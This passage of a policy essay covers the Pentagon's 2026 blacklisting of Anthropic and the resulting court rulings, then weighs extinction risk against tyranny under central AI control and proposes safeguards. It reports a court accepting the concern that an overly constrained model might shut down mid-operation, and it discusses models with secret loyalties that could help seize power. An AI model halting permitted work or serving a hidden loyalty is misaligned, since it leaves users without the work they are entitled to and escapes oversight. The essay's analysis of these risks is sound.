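Hegseth then told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). In March he formally declared the company's technology a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

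Pentagon officials said that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war, and that all the government's uses would be lawful. They denied that the quarrel was about weapons or surveillance (OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026)). Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the military and said it objected only to two broad kinds of use, fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought AI too unreliable for such weapons, and Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

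Courts have disagreed over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed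 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The argument for outside control partly supports the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic. But in this case the state was trying to remove limits that the company had placed on it. A company also can't reliably protect civil liberties. Hegseth's order allowed six months to move the work to another provider, and if that provider accepts the government's terms, Anthropic's limits protect nobody. Limits on surveillance would be more secure in a law.

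The conflict also illustrates a danger of licensing. Hegseth could take away Anthropic's military business, but he could not stop it from training models. If the administration had also controlled Anthropic's licence, it could have delayed approval until the company dropped its conditions, without admitting the reason.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

A permanent tyranny would be an existential risk even if it killed no one. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, makes this point but adds that a single government would make most other existential risks easier to manage.

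Suppose that central control of AI lowers the chance of extinction by *x* percentage points and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *y* points. Let extinction count as a loss of 1 and permanent tyranny as a loss of *t*. If nothing else differs, central control is worthwhile when

*x* > *t* × *y*

An authority that reduced the chance of extinction from 5 to 2 per cent would have an *x* of 3. The table shows the net benefit, *x* − *ty*, in percentage points of extinction risk.

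| How bad permanent tyranny is | *y* = 1 | *y* = 5 | *y* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad as extinction (*t* = 0.1) | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2 |
| Half as bad (*t* = 0.5) | +2.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Equally bad (*t* = 1) | +2 | −2 | −7 |
| Twice as bad (*t* = 2) | +1 | −7 | −17 |

Two people who agree about every probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions. If *y* is 5, someone who thinks tyranny half as bad as extinction should accept central control, and someone who thinks them equally bad should refuse it. Anyone who believes that a life of terror is worse than no life could reasonably rate tyranny as worse than extinction.

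Caplan's figures imply a *y* of 24.9 for replacing today's countries with a single government. An *x* of 3 would justify the change only if *t* were below about 0.12. But *t* depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, and would recover fully after a thousand years of tyranny, the tyranny would spoil only a thousandth of that future. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore worry most about whether a tyranny could ever end, although a thousand years of it would be as bad as a permanent one for the people who had to live under it.

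The sign of *y* is uncertain too. Central control might prevent a coup by the head of an AI company. If that danger is larger than the danger from the state, *y* is negative and control reduces both risks. The estimate of *x* may also be too high, because a ruler with the only advanced AI, and nobody free to criticise him, could be reckless with it.

### Designs that limit both dangers

Caplan's 25 per cent refers to a world government with all the usual powers of a state. An agency that could only inspect data centres and stop training runs should be much less dangerous. Lawmakers could forbid it to own advanced models, command police or read private messages. These limits would have a drawback, since the atomic consultants of 1946 had good reasons to think an authority would soon know too little if it built nothing.

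Another safeguard is to make it easier to stop a dangerous project than to use a dangerous capability. Suppose three separate authorities examine each training run, any one of them can stop it, and each misses 20 per cent of dangerous runs. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of dangerous runs. This arrangement also produces more false alarms. If each authority wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe runs, together they will stop about 27 per cent, so builders would need a quick appeal.

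Nobody should be able to use a surveillance system or a powerful military AI alone. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties, each of which sees only what it needs to. If three parties must agree, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse, all three will do so only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if one president appoints all three, they may make the same decision, and the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

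Davidson and colleagues would also restrict the AI systems themselves. They want governments and companies to agree that no system may help anyone seize power illegally, and that military systems must obey the law rather than a particular person. They want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest models. Enforcing these rules takes the same technical skill as preventing loss of control, because a loyalty that a programmer hid may be as hard to find as an aim that a model acquired by accident.

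Courts and expiry dates can limit a power that lawmakers have already granted, but they work badly when the power is used in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let officials demand business records for terrorism investigations and made the power expire after about four years. Congress renewed it, and from 2006 a court that meets behind closed doors let the National Security Agency use it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed the collection. The power lapsed a few weeks later, and Congress restored it only with a ban on bulk collection. The expiry date gave critics a chance to force this change, but for years they had not known about the program.

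Expiry dates also need someone to enforce them. Roman dictators held office for at most six months, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar took the title without that limit. Rival centres of power are the usual protection against this. Keeping several independent countries makes a permanent world tyranny less likely, but it also preserves the rivalry that pushes builders to hurry. As a compromise, countries could agree by treaty to enforce the same limits at home and inspect one another. This would give up some protection against extinction so that no single government controls everyone.

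An expiry date could be dangerous if it applied to the limits on AI builders. If a ban on some kind of training lapsed during a dispute in Congress, builders could resume that training even though it was no safer than before. Congress could instead keep the limits in force until it repeals them, and have the state's powers of surveillance and emergency command expire unless it renews them.
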